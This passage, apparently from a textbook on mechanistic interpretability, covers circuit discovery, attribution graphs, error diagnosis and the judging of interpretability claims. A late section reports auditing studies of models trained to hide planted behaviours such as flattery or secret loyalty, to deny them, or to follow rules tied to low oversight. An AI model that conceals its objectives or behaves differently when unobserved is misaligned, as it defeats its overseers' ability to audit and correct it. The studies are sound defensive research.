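- The circuit performance ratio is the area under the faithfulness curve. It rewards finding components that help the model to answer correctly, and higher is better.
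- The circuit-model distance is the area between the curve and 1. It rewards matching the full model, including components that work against the right answer, and 0 is best.

One method had a performance ratio of 3.20 on indirect object identification in Gemma-2 2B, which means its circuits favoured the correct name far more strongly than the full model did. Such circuits help researchers find what supports a behaviour, but they do not accurately describe what the model does.

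### Exact patching, gradients and learned masks

An edge in a circuit is a connection that carries one component's output to another's input. Each block can take input from all earlier blocks, so even GPT-2 small has about 32,500 edges. Exact patching needs one run per edge for each pair of prompts, or about 3.25 million runs for 100 pairs.

Attribution patching estimates all these effects at once. The analyst runs the model on both prompts and computes the gradient of the measure. For a component with activation *a*,

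effect of patching ≈ ( *a*(altered) − *a*(original) ) · ∂*m*/∂*a*

This takes two forward passes and one backward pass per pair, or 300 passes for 100 pairs. The estimate assumes *m* changes at a steady rate as the activation moves from one value to the other, so it fails where *m* levels off, as gradient times input does for words. Integrated gradients reduce this error by averaging the gradient at several points, usually five, between the two values.

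A learned mask assigns each edge a number between 0 and 1, and training adjusts all the numbers together to preserve the model's output while keeping as few edges as possible. It can therefore account for edges that matter only in combination, which exact and attribution patching miss because they assess each edge separately.

The table gives circuit-model distances from MIB for three cases in which Mueller and colleagues could run all the methods. Lower is better.

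| Method | Computing cost | Main source of error | GPT-2, indirect objects | Qwen-2.5, indirect objects | Qwen-2.5, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact patching | One run per edge | Ignores combinations of edges | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| Attribution patching | Three passes in all | Also assumes a steady rate of change | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| Attribution patching with integrated gradients on the inputs | About five times as much | Reduces the error from the steady rate | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
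| Learned mask | Many training steps and a lot of memory | May settle on one of several good circuits | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 |
| Random edges | None | – | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Attribution patching with integrated gradients did best on average across MIB's tasks and models. Exact patching did much worse on Qwen, which is surprising because it measures the effects that the gradient methods only estimate. Mueller and colleagues ran exact patching on fewer examples because it takes more compute, and they point out that the effects of single edges may not predict what happens when many are removed at once. Exact patching also did worse on a model that they had trained to contain a known circuit. It scored 0.28 at identifying the true edges, where 0.5 is guessing, and the best gradient method scored 0.81.

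These distances are a poor measure of how well a method finds small circuits. Each distance is an area over the share of edges included, so circuits with more than half of all edges determine half of it. A method whose circuits recovered nothing with up to 5% of the edges and everything with more would have a distance of 0.05, close to the best results. But 5% of GPT-2's edges is over 1,600, more than anyone could interpret one by one.

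Arad and colleagues report that three teams entered eight methods in the circuit track of the BlackboxNLP 2025 shared task. One team averaged the edge scores of three gradient methods and a learned mask. On indirect object identification in GPT-2, this average had a performance ratio of 2.43, compared with 1.85 for integrated gradients on the inputs. It also did best on both Qwen tasks, though its lead on multiple choice was small (1.19 to 1.16).

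Another team noticed that the same edge could help on some examples and hurt on others. They recomputed the edge scores on many resamples of the data and dropped edges whose sign was unstable. This filtering, combined with changes to how they selected the remaining edges, matched or slightly improved on the best earlier distances for indirect objects in most models. On multiple choice in Llama-3.1 8B, it did much worse than integrated gradients, with a distance of 0.45 compared with 0.14. Combining methods and filtering edges both look useful, but most of the improvements in distance are only about 0.01.

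### Attribution graphs

A circuit of attention heads and feed-forward blocks inherits the problem that each of these parts may do several unrelated things. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, a paper from Anthropic, build circuits out of features instead. Their attribution graphs show how features influence each other on a single prompt:

1. Train a transcoder. A sparse autoencoder rebuilds a vector from features, whereas a transcoder reads the input of a feed-forward block and uses features to predict the block's output. In the cross-layer version, a feature can also contribute to the outputs of later blocks.
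2. Run the original model on the prompt, then substitute the features for its feed-forward blocks. Fix the attention weights and the normalisation at their original values, and add an error term for whatever the features miss. The result matches the original model exactly, but only on this prompt.
3. Compute the edges. The influence of feature *s* on feature *t* is *s*'s activation times the weight of the connection between them. If a "Texas" feature has an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5 to a "say Austin" feature, it contributes 2.0. A feature's total input is the sum of all such contributions.
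4. Prune the graph. By default, this removes about nine in ten nodes, and the share of the computation that the graph accounts for falls by about 20%.
5. Group features with similar meanings, usually by hand.
6. Intervene on these groups in the original model and check whether the effects agree with the graph.

A companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller commercial model. On the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph showed "Dallas" features activating "Texas" features, which combined with "capital" features to promote "Austin". A more direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin" was also active. To test the intermediate step, the team suppressed the Texas features and activated California features taken from a prompt about Oakland. The model then answered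 "Sacramento".

For the Sydney model, such a graph might show that a direct path from "Australia" to "Sydney" outweighs a path from "Australia" and "capital" to "Canberra". This would be more informative than only finding the head that contributed 0.51, because it would also show what the head competes with.

Lindsey and colleagues say the graphs gave them "satisfying insight" on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. That fraction is their own judgment rather than a measured success rate, and the published cases come from the successes. Even in those cases, they estimate that they captured only a small fraction of the mechanisms.

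The replacement model also does not fully match the original. When Ameisen and colleagues left out the error terms in a small 18-layer model, the best transcoder gave the same next token as the original on only 50% of test prompts. They had excluded prompts on which the original was wrong or very confident, so the figure for ordinary text could be higher. With the error terms included, one feature's influence on another in the graph had a correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first feature in the original model. Changes to the original and the replacement had similar effects one layer later, but the differences grew over further layers. A long chain in a graph therefore needs its own intervention test, even if each link looks right.

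Because the method fixes the attention weights, it can show what information moved between words but not why a head attended where it did. In the indirect-object task, it would not show how the S-inhibition heads direct the name movers' attention to Mary. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extended the graphs to explain attention weights through pairs of features.

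Other groups have since rebuilt the method for open models. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, in a joint report from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI and other organisations, describe a similar Texas step in Gemma-2 2B, again alongside a shortcut. They say users had generated over 7,000 graphs on the Neuronpedia website. They also describe a limit that better transcoders may not remove. A graph traces one calculation, such as 57 + 39, and doesn't directly show how the model adds numbers in general. For addition, the graphs show features that act like entries in a lookup table, while other researchers have found evidence that models represent numbers on a helix and add them using something like trigonometry. Transcoders can break up such a structure even when they reproduce the outputs. In many other cases, error terms account for so much of a graph that nobody can trace the important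 paths.

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) uses attribution graphs to study planning in models of different sizes, and *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends them to a version of Gemma 3 that also processes images. In the image study, human experts still derive the final circuit. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) tries to reduce this manual work by grouping related features automatically.

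### The choice of ablation

The circuit a researcher finds depends on how they switch off the rest of the model, which is one difficulty with calling a faithful circuit the model's mechanism for a task. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) ran ACDC on the indirect-object task. ACDC is a program that goes through a model's edges one by one and removes those that can be patched with hardly any change to the output. At the same threshold, its circuits averaged 353 edges when the replacement activations came from altered prompts and 2,195 when they were zeros. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports that replacing activations with zeros led to completely different conclusions about the same neurons than replacing them with activations from other inputs.

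Part of this disagreement arises because the ablations remove different information. If an altered prompt changes only the names, its activations still carry the grammar of the sentence, and the circuit only has to account for the choice of name. If the activations are replaced with zeros, the circuit also has to supply everything else that the later layers need. Neither circuit is wrong, but a description of either is incomplete unless it includes the ablation that defines the circuit. MIB's finding that replacements from altered prompts give the best circuits has a similar explanation, since the benchmark evaluates circuits with the same kind of replacement.

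### Several circuits for one task

Chen and colleagues also searched for circuits that share as few edges as possible, by finding one circuit and then repeating the search with a penalty for reusing its edges. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2, they found two circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges, that each chose the right name every time with all other edges set to zero. The edges outside each circuit did no better than guessing, so both circuits passed a test of necessity too. Yet the two shared only 96 edges, or 4.1% of the distinct edges in the pair. Chen and colleagues found similar pairs for eight other tasks.

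The overlap is about twice the roughly 46 edges that two random sets of the same sizes would share, though they call it close to chance. The shared edges are also important despite being few. The circuits from 20 searches averaged 929 edges and had only 11 in common, but these 11 alone were enough to pick the right name over 90% of the time.

Chen and colleagues extracted a circuit of just three of the 11 edges, which gives the right answer 86.7% of the time. It runs from the input through the first feed-forward block to a single attention head, then to the output. Wang and colleagues had classified this head as a negative name mover, which may explain why the circuit succeeds. With no input to direct its attention, the head would spread its weight evenly over the sentence and lower the score of every name in it. "John" occurs twice and "Mary" once, so the score for "John" would fall more.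 The circuit would then get the right answer by a shortcut, and studying it would reveal little about how the intact model does it.

Even these three edges are not essential. Chen and colleagues treated sentences that mention Mary first and sentences that mention John first as separate tasks, and found accurate circuits for each that did not include these edges. In the full model, removing any one of the three left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two lowered it to about 31%.

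Chen and colleagues conclude that a circuit is one of many valid realisations of a task, and that the usual practice of looking for a single smallest circuit is mistaken. They still regard circuits as meaningful and causally relevant.

One reply is that their test of success is too easy to pass. A circuit counts as right if it scores Mary above John by any margin, whatever it does to the rest of the vocabulary. Their own results support this. With another method, the lowest overlap between circuits from different random starts was 6% when training rewarded only the right choice between names, and 34% when it rewarded matching the model's probabilities for all words. Stricter tests therefore rule out many of the alternatives, but not all.

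In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) argue that circuits can look different and still perform the same computation. They studied a copying task, in which a model sees a sequence such as "A B C D … A B C" and has to continue with D. They divided the vocabulary into four bands by token frequency in the training data and used ACDC to extract 75 circuits from five Pythia models. The circuits for rare tokens were larger and had different edges, as though the models processed rare tokens differently.

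Running each circuit on the other bands did not support this. Edges found only with rare tokens also helped with common ones, and in every model except the smallest, the edges shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Repeating the search within a single band also produced different circuits. The search seems to choose among redundant edges, and small differences in the data can change which ones it chooses.

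A test might find no difference because it is too weak, so the team also trained small networks to follow two rules that relied on different components, and their procedure detected the difference. They can't rule out differences at particular positions or between features inside a component, and their largest model has only 1.4 billion parameters.

Many researchers select particular edges for a circuit but then test it with every outgoing connection of the components involved, which can make the circuit look better. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this practice raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected edges. They recommend testing the exact edges, repeating the search, and keeping the edges that most searches select.

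The number of alternative circuits may also depend on the model's confidence. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in three model families, using natural-language questions. It found that alternatives were common when the model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident. If that pattern holds here, a single circuit for the Sydney answer, which had a probability of only 0.55, would deserve little trust.

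### From templates to varied text and long answers

Wang and colleagues' sentences each follow one of 15 templates, and a circuit found using such sentences may depend on the templates' wording. Chen and colleagues showed that attribution patching selects different edges when only the names in the sentences change. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite earlier work in which the indirect-object circuit failed systematically on some ordinary inputs.

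*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) tested whether circuits found on one variant of the indirect-object task transfer to others. It used attribution patching to find circuits with 5% of GPT-2's edges. A circuit found on sentences with two people had a faithfulness of −0.62 on sentences with three, which means it favoured the right answer less than the fully ablated network did. Even on sentences with two people, though, its faithfulness was only 0.07, so there was hardly any performance to transfer. The same method did much better on MIB, with a distance of 0.03, but small circuits barely affect that measure.

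An alternative is to find a separate circuit for each question, as *Query Circuits* does with multiple-choice benchmarks. This avoids assuming that one circuit covers all inputs, but each circuit explains only the model's behaviour on its own question. The method also needs a control, because random circuits scored about 0.1 to 0.2 rather than 0 on two of the benchmarks.

Long answers are harder still to explain, since nearly all of these methods explain one next token, and each token of a long answer has its own computation. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) traces selected tokens in a chain of thought and condenses the results into a graph for each sentence. This keeps the amount of computation manageable, but the answer may have been determined at tokens that weren't selected. An analyst therefore has to test each graph and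 also show that the explanation doesn't depend on which tokens were selected.

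## Diagnosing errors

Circuit researchers often set aside the prompts that a model gets wrong. An analyst who diagnoses errors starts from those prompts and asks what they have in common, what causes them and what change would remove them. The work has six steps:

1. Collect the model's errors, along with its correct answers to similar questions.
2. Group the errors by a shared property, and compare the error rates inside and outside each group.
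3. Propose a cause that predicts where the model will fail next.
4. Test the prediction on new cases, ideally by changing only the suspected cause.
5. Repair the model, the data or the questions, depending on the cause.
6. Check on new cases that the errors have gone and that nothing else has become worse.

### From errors to a group

Suppose the publisher of the geography app asks the invented Sydney model 1,000 questions, and the model gets 50 wrong. Thirty of these errors are on the 100 questions about capitals that are not their country's largest city.

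error rate in the group = 30 / 100 = 30%

error rate elsewhere = 20 / 900 ≈ 2.2%

Finding a pattern in a model's errors requires comparing them with the questions it answered correctly. Suppose a model gets 50 of 1,000 questions wrong, and 45 of those 50 name a country. If 900 of the 1,000 questions name a country, the error rate is 5% both with and without one, so the errors are not associated with naming a country.

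A search through many groups of questions will also find some with high error rates by chance. Suppose a program compares 200 groups of 20 questions each, and the model's true error rate is 5% on all of them. Each group has a 1.6% chance of containing four or more errors, an observed error rate of at least 20%. On average, the program would find about three such groups, and if the groups are independent, it has a 96% chance of finding at least one. On 20 new questions of the same kind, the model would make one error on average, so the apparent weakness would disappear.

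The group of capitals has too many errors to be an accident of this sort. If the true error rate were 5%, 100 questions would produce about 5 errors, and 30 errors would be practically impossible even in a search through thousands of groups. The publisher still needs new questions to measure the size of the problem, because a search tends to pick out groups on which the model happened to do unusually badly.

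### Tools for grouping errors

Many researchers group errors by reading a sample and labelling each one by hand. Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues (2019) looked at ten papers that did this and found that the samples contained 50 to 200 errors, often less than 5% of the total. Their tool, Errudite, replaces the labels with queries that run on the whole dataset. For example, the label "long questions" becomes the query "questions of more than 20 tokens".

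Their main example concerns BiDAF, a 2016 model that answers questions by selecting words from a passage. Four of the ten specialists in their user study suspected that BiDAF is confused by distractors, which are other items in the passage of the same type as the answer. For example, when asked for a person, it picks the wrong person. A query found that in 192 errors, 5.7% of the total, the model chose the wrong name or number of the right type. But BiDAF was right on 80% of questions whose answer is a name, date or similar item, and on 79% of those whose passage also contains another item of that type. Wu and colleagues conclude that potential distractors do not reduce its accuracy much.

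This comparison can understate the effect of distractors, because the questions with distractors are part of the larger group. If they made up 90% of that group, an average accuracy of 80% would require about 89% accuracy on the questions without distractors, and distractors would then lower accuracy by ten points. The analyst should compare questions with distractors to questions without them.

To test whether distractors caused the errors, Wu and colleagues replaced the wrongly chosen words in all 192 passages with the symbol "#". BiDAF then gave the right answer in 48% of cases. In 29% it chose another wrong answer, almost always a different distractor, and in 23% it selected the same place in the passage, even though only "#" was left there. Distractors therefore seem to contribute to many of these errors, but those in the last group have some other cause.

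Queries also show how vague hand-made labels can be. Wu and colleagues asked the ten specialists to reproduce a published group of errors consisting of answers with imprecise boundaries. The specialists were confident they had succeeded (4.8 out of 5 on average), but their groups covered from 13.8% to 45.2% of BiDAF's errors. One included answers that were off by at most two words at each end, while another required a high overlap with the right answer.

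*The Language Interpretability Tool* (Tenney, Wexler and colleagues, 2020) combines grouping with word scores, editing and model comparison in a browser. In one case, the paper examines a model that decides which person a pronoun refers to. When the pronoun referred to a worker in an occupation where fewer than a quarter of workers are women, the model resolved male pronouns correctly 83% of the time and female pronouns 37.5% of the time.

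Another of their cases shows that such a tool can suggest a cause without testing it. A summarisation model wrongly wrote that a cricketer "was replaces as captain by former captain". The tool retrieved the 25 most similar training examples, which contained "captain" 34 times, "former" 16 times and "replaced by" three times. Tenney and colleagues took this as a sign that the training data favoured the phrase. But examples chosen for their similarity to a sentence about a captain will mention captains, so the counts need to be compared with those for similar sentences that the model got right. The interface also handles only about 10,000 examples at once.

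Errudite works only if the analyst already has a hypothesis to turn into a query. *iSEA* (2022) instead automatically searches for groups of inputs with many errors, based on the words they contain.

### Finding where two models differ

Free text often has no single right answer, which makes errors hard to count. Tjuatja and Neubig (2025), in *BehaviorBox*, look instead for kinds of text that one model predicts better than another. Their method has four steps:

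1. For each word in a large collection of text, record the probability that each of the two models gives it. Add a vector of 768 numbers from a third model, which represents the word in its context.
2. Train a sparse autoencoder with 3,000 features on the combined vectors. Two probabilities would hardly count among 770 numbers, so the researchers scale them up to 70% of the vector's size.
3. Collect up to 50 words on which each feature is most active. Keep the feature only if the models' probabilities for these words differ enough, for instance by a median of more than 0.1.
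4. Have a language model describe each group and reject incoherent ones. The researchers then correct or discard bad descriptions.

One study compared language models on about 80 million words of web pages, books, code and other text. Models with 13 billion parameters did better than those with 7 billion on archaic spellings and dialect. The chat version of Llama 2 7B predicted the text much worse overall than the original, with a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 13.9 compared with 9.9. Even so, 17 of the 26 features that separated the two favoured the chat version, many of them related to narrative style and set phrases. Llama 2 and OLMo 2 models of the same size had almost the same perplexity but differed on more features than any other pair. Many of these features concerned formatting, such as tabs and quotation marks.

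BehaviorBox selects its groups and measures the differences on the same words, so its findings are hypotheses that need testing on new data. Tjuatja and Neubig partly do this by checking whether the 13-billion-parameter models also write differently. They chose eight strings, such as "https" and the comma, and counted them in 500 new texts from each model. The counts of six strings differed significantly in the predicted direction. Correcting for eight tests would lower the significance threshold from 0.05 to about 0.006, and three of the six differences would remain significant.

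### Five causes and their repairs

A group shows where a model fails, but errors in the same group can have different causes.

| Cause | Evidence for it | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Missing knowledge | The model fails however the analyst words the question | Add the facts to the training data, or let the model look them up |
| Knowledge present but not used | The model answers correctly in another wording, or a probe finds the answer | Change the prompt, or train the model to use what it has learned |
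| A shortcut learned from the data | Errors follow the shortcut, even when the prompt states the right answer | Train on examples where the shortcut fails |
| An ambiguous question | Informed people give different answers | Reword the question, or accept several answers |
| A wrong label | A reliable source contradicts the answer key | Correct the key |

Checking the answer key is a good first step because it requires no experiments on the model. Suppose two of the 30 errors on capitals are correct answers that were marked wrong because the key is outdated. The key still lists Lagos for Nigeria and Almaty for Kazakhstan, but both countries moved their capitals in the 1990s. Two more errors are on ambiguous questions. Bolivia's constitution names Sucre as the capital, but the government sits in La Paz, and South Africa has three capitals. In the other 26 errors, the model names the country's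 largest city.

The analyst now asks the 26 questions again as "Which city is the seat of government of …?", and the model gets 17 right. It must have had some information about those capitals, so adding documents that state them would not target the cause of those errors. However, the new wording might just push the model away from large cities. To rule this out, the analyst should also ask the new question about countries such as France, where the answer should still be Paris. The model may not have learned the other nine capitals, but another wording might still elicit them.

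Supplying the fact in the prompt helps detect a shortcut. If the model still names the largest city in the test with the made-up country of Veloria, missing knowledge can't be the reason for the error. A shortcut can also explain why a model fails to use what it knows, so both causes may apply to the same error.

Wrong labels are harder to find in training data than in a test set, because there are far more examples to check. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) cites work that used influence functions to find mislabelled training examples and raise a model's accuracy by correcting for them.

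Several causes can combine to lower a score. *DeformAr* (Younes, 2025) investigates why models recognise names less well in Arabic than in English. BERT reached an F1 score of over 92 on English, while an Arabic version reached 84 despite being pretrained on more text. Younes names tokenisation, data quality and inconsistent labels as possible causes, and argues that studying each separately hides how they interact. For example, retraining on better labels may help little if the tokeniser still splits Arabic words in unhelpful places.

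### Repair as a test of the diagnosis

If a diagnosis is right, a repair aimed at the cause should remove the errors. Orgad and colleagues argue that researchers should compare such repairs with simple alternatives and check that the repairs work in other settings and do not change unrelated behaviour.

Suppose the developers think the Sydney model relies on a shortcut. They train copies of it on different sets of 200 questions, then test each copy on places that appear in none of the sets. The table gives made-up error counts.

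| Extra training | Errors on 100 capitals that are not the largest city | Errors on 100 capitals that are |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28 | 3 |
| Only capitals that are not the largest city | 9 | 14 |
| Both kinds of capital | 11 | 3 |
| Rivers and mountains | 25 | 3 |

Training only on capitals that are not the largest city removes 19 errors but adds 11, probably because the model has learned to avoid large cities. The mixed set works almost as well without this side effect. The control questions, about rivers and mountains, barely help, so the improvement must come from something specific to capitals. If they had also reduced the errors to 11, the result would not be evidence about the shortcut.

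The developers should also try an instruction such as "Name the seat of government, even if it is a small city." Orgad and colleagues cite a benchmark, AxBench, in which prompting and fine-tuning often controlled models better than interpretability methods did. If the instruction works, the more elaborate repair is unnecessary, but the diagnosis could still be correct, because the instruction might work by counteracting the same shortcut.

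### Looking for a planted shortcut

Nobody knows for certain what causes a natural error, so researchers also train models with a known flaw and test whether a method reveals it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues did this with image classifiers in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022). One task was to estimate a child's age from an X-ray of the hand, and they added a hospital's tag to all the training images of one age group. They counted a model as flawed if adding the tag to other images moved more than 85% of them into that group, and as sound if it moved fewer than 10%.

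When an image contained the tag, maps of the important pixels tended to highlight it in flawed models. On a similarity scale with a maximum of 1, these maps scored between 0.47 and 0.88 against an ideal map that marks only the tag, depending on the task and method. But maps from sound models, which ignored the tag, scored between 0.41 and 0.81, so a highlighted tag is weak evidence that the model relies on it. If a user doesn't know about the tag and looks only at images without one, no map can highlight it.

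Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people whether they would recommend models for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The median rating of flawed models was 4 without explanations and 3 with any of three kinds of explanation, so people became less sure but did not reject the models. When the researchers warned people about possible shortcuts, the median fell to 2, but only with the method that measures the effect of a concept the user names in advance. These explanations are better suited to checking for a suspected shortcut than to discovering an unknown one.

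*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes how general this result is, arguing that some explanations may reveal unknown shortcuts. It also proposes a measure for comparing types of explanation on this task. For text, Adebayo and colleagues cite a study by Bastings and colleagues in which the success of word scores depended on the task, the dataset and the shortcut.

### Auditing models with hidden behaviour

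In recent tests, researchers plant a behaviour that the model also conceals. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes auditing games, in which researchers judge a tool by how much it helps an auditor uncover the behaviour. It cites several examples, including 2025 work by Marks and colleagues on a model with a hidden objective.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) extended this approach to 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each trained to have one of 14 behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country. Half the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from invented documents that describe it. All were then trained not to confess to it, by one of two methods.

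The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with the model, usually had one extra tool, and finished by making ten guesses. An audit succeeded if any guess was right. With ten guesses, one could be right by luck, so the differences between tools are more informative than the success rates.

| Extra tool | Needs access to activations | Successful audits |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 35.5% |
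| Continuing raw text, with prompts from a second model | No | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with prompts from a second model | No | 53.2% |
| Continuing an answer that the auditor has begun, with prompts from a second model | No | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques, with the auditor's own prompts | No | 34.5–35.0% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

The first three techniques helped only when a second model supplied many varied prompts. Their advantage appeared mainly in the models that had learned from documents.

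On models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, the average success rate rose from 40.2% without extra tools to 46.9% with one of five interpretability tools. The rate reached 86.6% when the same models were made to continue raw text. On models that had learned from conversations, it was about 34% with or without the interpretability tools. Sparse autoencoders and the logit lens gave little benefit on any type of model.

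Even when a tool produces useful evidence, the auditor may fail to use it. Sheshadri and colleagues found that agents used some tools too rarely, could not separate relevant output from noise, or did not turn the evidence into a hypothesis. A low success rate may therefore reflect a weak auditor as well as a weak tool. In their study, the most helpful interpretability tools were activation oracles, which are models that describe activations in words, and a form of steering. However, Barez and colleagues report another study in which activation oracles gave agents no clear benefit.

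### When the model's own explanation is enough

An auditor with an interpretability tool may succeed because of the model's own explanations rather than the tool's output. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) separate the two in *Pando* by controlling the model's explanations. They trained 720 versions of Gemma-2-2B to answer yes or no according to a hidden rule that used one to four of ten facts in the prompt. A rule might depend on whether logging is off and oversight is low. They trained a third of the models to state their true rule and a third to state a false one, and gave the rest no training in explanation.

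The auditor saw ten random questions with the model's answers, sometimes with the output of a tool, and had to predict the model's other answers. Zhong and colleagues prove a limit on how much a tool can help an ideal auditor:

gain in accuracy ≤ √( ½ *I*(*Y*; *W* | *D*, *V*, *X*) )

Here *Y* is the model's answer to a new question *X*, *W* is the tool's output, *D* is the ten examples and *V* is the model's explanation. *I* measures only the information that *W* adds to *X*, *D* and *V*. If the explanation already states the full rule, *I* is zero and no tool can improve the prediction.

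When the models gave truthful explanations of their decisions, those explanations worked at least as well as any interpretability tool. When they gave no explanation or a false one, gradient-based scores for the input raised accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. The logit lens, sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit. Zhong and colleagues found that the gradient scores reflected which facts determined the decision, while the other tools mostly reflected which facts were in the prompt and their values.

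The auditor could not choose its own questions, though. A real auditor could discover much of a simple rule by changing one fact at a time, without access to the model's internals, so gradients might help less in practice.

### Planted and natural flaws

*Would this change your answer?* objects that researchers plant these behaviours with narrow fine-tuning, so results can depend heavily on how they trained the model. The paper says it is unclear whether a tool that helps with planted behaviours will help with natural ones. The AuditBench results support this concern, since the same behaviours were much easier to find in models that had learned them from documents. Sheshadri and colleagues also cite evidence that simple interpretability techniques can recover the material used to fine-tune some such models. A tool might succeed by detecting recent fine-tuning, which would not help it find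 a flaw that developed gradually during pretraining.

Zhong and colleagues reply that failures on planted flaws are still informative, because a method that performs poorly on a simple, known rule is unlikely to work on a harder real case. This is plausible but not certain, since a small round of fine-tuning may leave a fainter trace in the activations than behavior the model learned over its whole training. Researchers could test tools on natural flaws that others have confirmed by experiment, such as BERT's reliance on word overlap in HANS, and see whether a person or model with no knowledge of the published result can find them.

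## Judging the claims of an interpretability study

Interpretability studies rarely have a known right answer to check against, except in tests with planted flaws. So a reader has to judge from the paper whether the experiments support the conclusion, and the wording is a good place to start.

### Three levels of evidence

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, sort evidence into three levels, following the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Association shows that two things occur together. Intervention shows that changing one thing changes another, on average over the inputs tested. A counterfactual claim is about what would have happened in one particular run if something had been different. Evidence at one level can't establish a claim at a higher level.

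Their main example is refusal. Suppose a probe can predict from a layer's activations whether a model will refuse a request. This supports the claim that refusal is readable from that layer, but it doesn't show that the layer causes refusal. An earlier layer might detect a dangerous topic and pass the information both to this layer and to the parts that produce the refusal. If researchers overwrite the layer's activations and the model refuses more often, they can claim that this intervention affects refusal under the conditions tested. They can't claim to have found *the* refusal mechanism, because other routes through the model may have the same effect. To make a counterfactual claim, they would have to say which change in activations would have made the model refuse a particular prompt that got past its safeguards.

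An average effect across prompts can't establish the effect on any single prompt. If ablating a head lowers the logit difference by 0.5 on average, the drop could be 0.5 on every prompt, or 1.0 on half of them and zero on the rest.

Joshi and colleagues argue that most counterfactual claims in the field rest only on interventions, while a counterfactual also requires a model of what stays fixed when something changes. This seems too strict for claims about a single activation, because the computation from prompt to probabilities is essentially deterministic. A researcher can rerun the same prompt with that activation changed and observe what the model would have output. Their objection is stronger for claims about concepts, because a condition like "if the model had not known that Canberra is the capital" doesn't specify which activations should change and which should stay the same.

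### Rewriting one claim

Suppose a paper about Sydney, an invented model, contains the claim "this attention head stores capital cities". The table gives a more careful version of this claim at each level.

| Level | What the researchers could write | Test it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Association | "We can read the capital from this head's output." | Convert the head's output into scores for words, and check whether the capital outranks other cities in the same country more often than it does for other heads |
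| Intervention | "On prompts like these, replacing this head's output often changes which capital the model names." | Insert the head's output from prompts about other countries, and compare the effect with that of other heads and with the effect on questions about currencies |
| Counterfactual | "On this run, the model would have answered 'Tokyo' instead of 'Paris' if the head had produced its output for Japan." | Rerun that prompt with only this output changed, let the later layers recompute, and claim nothing about other prompts |

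All three statements could be true of a head that stores nothing. A feed-forward block might retrieve "Paris" at the word "France", and the head might only copy it to the end of the prompt. To test for storage, the researchers would need to check whether the vectors the head reads already contain the capital. They could also edit the head's own weights and see whether the model then names different capitals but still gets other facts right. Even if this happened, other parts of the network might hold the same facts.

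### How often the wording exceeds the evidence

Joshi and colleagues also ran a pilot study of published claims. They selected 50 papers from 2021 to 2026 that cover the main types of method, and Claude Opus 4.5 extracted 186 claims from them. Following written rules, it gave each claim one level for its method and another for its wording. A linear probe is at level 1 and activation patching at level 2. "Predicts" is at level 1, "mediates" at level 2, and "encodes", "stores" and "the circuit" at level 3. The score is

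gap = max(0, level of wording − level of method)

If a paper trains a probe and reports that "the model encodes tense", the gap is 3 − 1 = 2.

Of the 185 claims with a valid score, 99 (53.5%) had a gap. The gap was one level in 76 claims and two levels in 23. The rate was almost the same in abstracts (53.3%) as elsewhere (52.9%), so lack of space doesn't explain the strong wording. Papers on circuits had the highest average rate, 64%, and applied papers had the lowest, 35%.

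These figures depend heavily on which model does the labelling. When seven language models labelled the same claims from a fixed prompt, the share with a gap ranged from 34.4% for DeepSeek V3 to 65.6% for Mistral Large. Claude Opus 4.5 had produced the main figure in an interactive session, with human oversight and tools for retrieving papers, but with the fixed prompt it found a gap in only 41.9% of claims. All seven models agreed on the level of the wording for just 34.4% of claims, and their overall agreement on wording fell short of the minimum that Joshi and colleagues had set in advance. Even good agreement would be limited evidence that the labels are right, since the models were trained on much of the same text.

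Joshi and colleagues conclude that 47–54% of claims are worded more strongly than their method supports. The lower figure, 47.0%, comes from recoding 12 claims whose wording was too strong only because of a conventional verb or the word "the". The differences between the seven models suggest a wider range.

The scheme is also inconsistent. The rules for the pilot put "encodes" at level 3, but the checklist that Joshi and colleagues offer other researchers treats "X encodes Y" as a claim of association. The pilot puts interchange interventions at level 2, but the checklist counts them as counterfactual evidence. Readers will probably disagree about how to classify a word that the paper itself classifies in two ways.

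A finding with a gap can still be true. One paper used to calibrate the labels had gaps of one or two levels, although several groups had replicated its results. Hedging doesn't close a gap, because the rules score "may encode" the same as "encodes". The pilot measures what a hasty reader might take from a sentence, which can be more than the researchers meant.

### Checking a study by running its code

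Careful wording doesn't help much if the experiment didn't work as described, and reviewers often lack the time to run the code. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) built MechEvalAgent, a system of AI agents that runs the code of mechanistic interpretability studies. They tested it on thirty studies, ten of each of three types.

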